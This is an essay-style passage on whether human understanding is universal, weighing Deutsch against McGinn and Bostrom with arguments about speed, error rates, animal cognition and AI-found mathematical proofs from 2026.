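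Patel tells Deutsch that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could understand quantum computing. Deutsch says they could, in principle. He argues that a group that large can't all have defective hardware, so they must lack software, meaning the knowledge and habits of thought of an educated culture. He compares them with a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it.

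This makes the claim nearly impossible to test, because if someone fails to learn quantum computing, we can always say that they didn't want it enough. Some students want very much to pass a mathematics course, work hard at it and still fail. Schooling and language explain much of the difference between adults, as Deutsch says, but not necessarily all of it.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, accepts the mathematics of universality but denies that it matters in practice. He writes that a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to carry out the steps of a Turing machine, and conceivably so could a gifted and docile chimpanzee. That person would still presumably never develop general relativity unaided. Since this kind of universality allows for the gap between that person and Einstein, it can't rule out a similar gap above Einstein.

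### Following steps and finding them

Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* imagines explaining the mathematics behind semiconductors to a younger self in kindergarten. The child could learn to carry out every operation, one at a time, but would have no idea what the operations were for. A child who forgot a step couldn't work it out again and might not notice it was missing.

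Deutsch distinguishes universal explainers from universal computers. He calls people universal explainers, which is the stronger claim, and says this ability seems to have arrived in humans in a single jump. But he says we have little explanation of how it arose, and he assumes only tentatively that there are no separate levels. Turing's theorem is about computing, so it doesn't support this assumption. Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. On that view, apes differ from us in their programs, and it is hard to see how we could know that no program would improve on ours.

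If Deutsch were wrong and human understanding were not universal, we might not notice. Our ordinary way of writing whole numbers is universal in a sense, since it can express any whole number, however large. It can't express one half, but someone who had only ever thought about whole numbers would not miss it. Similarly, if there were an idea that no human could grasp, no human could offer it as a counterexample to Deutsch.

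Finding a solution can be far harder than following it. Suppose that solving a problem requires noticing which 5 of 50 facts fit together. There are 2,118,760 possible sets, so a person who tries one a minute, day and night, would need about four years to try them all. Someone who is told the answer can check it in a minute. If the solution involves 10 of the 50 facts, there are about 10 billion possible sets, and trying them all would take nearly 20,000 years, but checking the answer would still take only a few minutes.

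A notebook is little help with such a search, because the person lacks a sense of which sets are worth trying. A mind that had this sense could finish in an afternoon. We could find its solutions ourselves in principle but not in practice, though we could learn them if taught.

Speed alone is a limited advantage. The participant who defended universality pointed out that the time many useful searches take grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra piece of a puzzle doubles the search, a mind that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more pieces in the same time, since 2²⁰ is about a million. This is a good reason not to expect huge gains from faster hardware, but it applies less to a mind with better judgement about where to look, which can avoid most of the search.

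### Problems closed to a kind of mind

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn precisely stated the view that Deutsch rejects. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property of the world if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Closure depends on the mind, so a monkey may be able to grasp a property that a rat cannot.

McGinn's own example is the link between consciousness and the brain. He argued that we can form concepts through introspection, which shows us our experiences but not our neurons, or through the senses, which show us neurons but not experiences. He thought that whatever connects the two is as natural as anything else in the world, but that we can't understand it by either method.

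If McGinn is right that closure depends on the mind, Deutsch's second option is less absurd than he makes it sound. Quantum theory is closed to chimpanzees, but it isn't supernatural. Similarly, even if we can't explain something, another mind might be able to. Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees don't explain anything at all, and that a mind which can explain anything can explain everything. But that last claim is the one in dispute, so he can't use it to refute McGinn.

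Nobody can tell a problem that is closed to human minds from one that is very hard, which weakens McGinn's argument. We would expect centuries of failure to explain consciousness in either case. Bostrom suggests something similar about philosophy as a whole, comparing our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, and his suggestion has the same weakness.

Bostrom has better evidence in people who lack one particular ability. Those with congenital amusia can't recognise or hum a simple tune, though they do normally in most other respects. Their general intelligence doesn't make up for the missing ability. In the same way, there may be talents that no human has ever had.

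Deutsch suggests that a device could supply the talent we lack. That might work, but it would change the mind that does the understanding. The commenter with the kindergarten example accepts that a gradually enhanced future self could understand anything, but doubts that it could come back and explain everything to the present self. So even if Deutsch is right about the device, it may be impossible to teach some solutions to people as they are now.

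### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom tries to explain how a mind could be far above ours by describing three forms of superintelligence. One form, a speed superintelligence, could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon if it ran 10,000 times as fast as a brain. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of thinking in a working day. Such a mind would differ from us only in speed, since a person who lived long enough could do the same work.

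Bostrom illustrates collective superintelligence by imagining a planet with a million times the Earth's population. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* doubted that this would help much, estimating that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. On either view, a million times as many scientists would produce much less than a million times as many discoveries.

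Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a mind that is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", but the definition leaves "qualitatively" unexplained. He adds that it would be at least as superior to us as we are to elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. But the gap between those animals and us doesn't overlap with the gap between us and a superintelligence, so we can't compare their sizes without a common scale, and nobody has one.

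Bostrom's description of the problems is more useful. Their parts would depend on one another in so many ways that nobody could solve and check each part separately. Solving them might also require new ways of representing the problem that are too complicated for us to discover or use. Literature may already have examples on a human scale. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

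Bostrom also distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first building a better mind. If people can build a superintelligence, we can indirectly reach any solution it can. Whether any solution is unreachable for us therefore depends on what counts as a tool. Few solutions would be unreachable if we could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer, but many could be if we had only pencils and ordinary software. Deutsch's argument is much more convincing when the tools include everything we might ever invent.

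Bostrom's book also imagines a future AI with an IQ of 6,455, as a hypothetical rather than a forecast. He says we would have no idea what such an AI could do, because it might have special methods for answering test questions and less general intelligence than a normal adult. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly warn that an excellent IQ result doesn't justify assuming broad abilities beyond the test.

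Bostrom compares systems on six tasks, including planning, persuasion, hacking and technological research, rather than by a score. He says a system has a "superpower" at one of these tasks if it does substantially better than the rest of civilisation combined, so only one system can have a given superpower at a time. Because this definition depends only on relative performance, a mind could have a superpower even if we could follow all of its thoughts.

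### How degree can look like kind

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and one mistake anywhere ruins the result. Three minds differ only in how often they get a single step right, and their mistakes are independent:

| Success rate per step | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 1 in 8 × 10²² |
| 0.99 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 95% | 61% |

All three minds in the table do the same thing, with different error rates, but someone who saw only the finished 50-step tasks would probably conclude that the mind at the top lacked an ability the other two had. If that mind had attempted the 500-step task once every second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ times, it would almost certainly have failed every time. It could succeed "given any amount of time", but the time needed is too long for this to be of any practical use.

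The gap nearly disappears if the mind can check each step and try again. At a success rate of 0.9, a step takes 1.11 tries on average, so the 50-step task takes about 56 tries instead of 50. This is why Bostrom's condition about checking matters so much. Checking and retrying also explains how two minds can differ greatly in finding solutions but little in following them, because a student with a written solution can reread each step until it makes sense.

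Temperature is the standard example of a quantity whose changes can produce differences in kind. Warming ice from half a degree below zero to half a degree above turns it into water, while warming water from 40 to 41 degrees has no noticeable effect. Michell adds that whether something melts depends on the substance as well as the temperature. A jump in performance likewise depends on the task as well as the mind. Raising the chance of success at each step from 90 to 99 percent raises success on the 50-step task from about 0.5 to 61 percent, but on a two-step task only from 81 to 98 percent.

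The example of melting ice shows only that a difference in kind between two results is weak evidence of a difference in kind between their causes. It can't show that mental ability is a quantity like temperature. The difference between ice and water still matters to anyone who wants to skate, even though the same physics governs both and one could therefore object that it is not a "real" difference in kind.

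### What separates us from chimpanzees

Chimpanzees seem to differ in kind from us in every sense of the phrase. They never discovered quantum theory, nobody could teach it to them, and people win any serious contest with them for control of a forest. But psychologists disagree about whether a new kind of thinking in humans explains these differences.

*Darwin's Mistake* (2008), by Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli, argues that human minds differ in kind from those of other animals. Many animals can learn to tell whether two things are the same. In the authors' view, only humans can reason about relations that don't depend on how things look, such as recognising that a lock is to a key as a tin is to a tin-opener. An animal that matches one pair of identical shapes with another may only be responding to how varied each picture looks. Language, mathematics and theories about hidden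 causes all need the more abstract ability, so its absence in other animals would explain many of the differences between them and humans.

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi propose that human brains can take in, hold and process more information than the brains of other primates. They argue that this general expansion made language and mathematics possible without any new basic operation.

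An earlier experiment they ran with Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues, published in 2020, fits this account. People and monkeys learned to put brackets in order and then had to order new combinations of brackets. One solution is to nest one pair inside another, as in ( [ ] ), and some researchers had thought only humans could form such structures. American adults, children aged three to five and adults from an indigenous group in Bolivia nested the brackets spontaneously. Monkeys did too, but only with additional exposure to the task.

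The result counts against the idea that nesting sets us apart, but it doesn't refute Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, who put the boundary at abstract relations. "Capacity" also needs a more precise meaning than brain size, since our brains are about three and a half times as large as a chimpanzee's but only a fifth as large as a sperm whale's.

Culture might explain much of the gap on either account. Suppose each generation of a species invents 10 new skills and passes on half of everything it knows. Its stock of skills settles at 20, where each generation loses 10 and gains 10. If it passes on 90 percent, the stock settles at 100, and at 99 percent it settles at 1,000. If it loses nothing, the stock grows forever. The individuals are equally inventive in all four cases, but after enough time the four species would seem to have quite different minds.

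Bostrom also thinks we dominate the planet largely because our greater intelligence lets us pass on culture more efficiently. *Superintelligence 8* asks why we should credit this to general intelligence rather than to improvements specific to storing and communicating information. The question is fair because two-year-olds did no better than chimpanzees on physical problems but twice as well on social ones.

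Culture can't fully explain distinctively human abilities, though. Bostrom points out that small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of them, while chimpanzees and dolphins don't acquire them even after intense training by people. So our brains must differ in some way that lets us use what others teach us. He concedes that even an isolated band inherits its language and tools from earlier generations, which makes it hard to separate the brain's contribution from culture's.

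These accounts have different implications for a mind more intelligent than ours. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, more of the same capacity once produced what looks like a difference in kind, and it could do so again. If the decisive step was the ability to grasp abstract relations, that step doesn't imply there will be another. If the difference came mostly from culture, a single brilliant machine might achieve less than its abilities suggest, but copies of a program could pass on nearly everything they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that regularly pool their memories, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour.

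### Mathematics that people did not find

In 2026, machines began to solve famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. People can directly test whether these solutions are unteachable by trying to follow them.

One is the invariant subspace problem, which asks, roughly, whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of that space within itself. For example, when a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that proves the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

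Another is the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that the number of steps had to grow essentially as the square of the length of the list. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams disprove that assumption by showing that the exponent can be 1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, this saves only about 1 percent of the steps for a list of a million numbers. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it.

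The 3SUM case is the better evidence that people can understand such results. Someone could check a proof line by line without understanding it, like the child who carries out operations without knowing what they are for. But simplifying a proof and getting a stronger result from it requires seeing what each part does. So people could be taught this proof, even though a machine found it and people had long failed to.

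Chess offers similar evidence. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then got better at finding the program's moves in positions of that kind.

Among the 300 most-discussed problems in djbinder's count, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This doesn't support the idea that machines have mostly solved problems whose answers are easy to check, such as those that a single counterexample settles. But the count doesn't include how many of the proofs people have understood, so it is weaker evidence on teaching than the 3SUM paper.

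People might not be able to follow everything a machine finds. The people who followed the 3SUM proof are leading specialists, and most adults would need years of study to follow it, if they could at all. The models also learned from human mathematics and wrote their proofs in its language, but a much more intelligent mind might use concepts that take longer than a lifetime to learn. We might then know that its results were true without knowing why, because a computer can check a formal proof that no person could read. Something like this happened in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than anyone could work through by hand.

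The new proofs also can't show that any of the solutions was beyond human mathematicians. They might have found the same counterexample in 2040, and a five-page proof is at least short enough for a person to have written. People can fail at a problem for many years and still be capable of solving it eventually, so even if a machine solved a problem that had been open for a thousand years, that would not prove that humans could never have done so.

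The evidence for a one-sided difference is stronger. The 32 problems resolved in six months exceed the total for 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The recent pace is therefore at least 68 times the average over those 34 years. Even so, mathematics in 2026 was less one-sided than chess, where a middling player cannot improve the champion's moves. In mathematics, Alman and Vassilevska Williams improved the machine's 3SUM proof.
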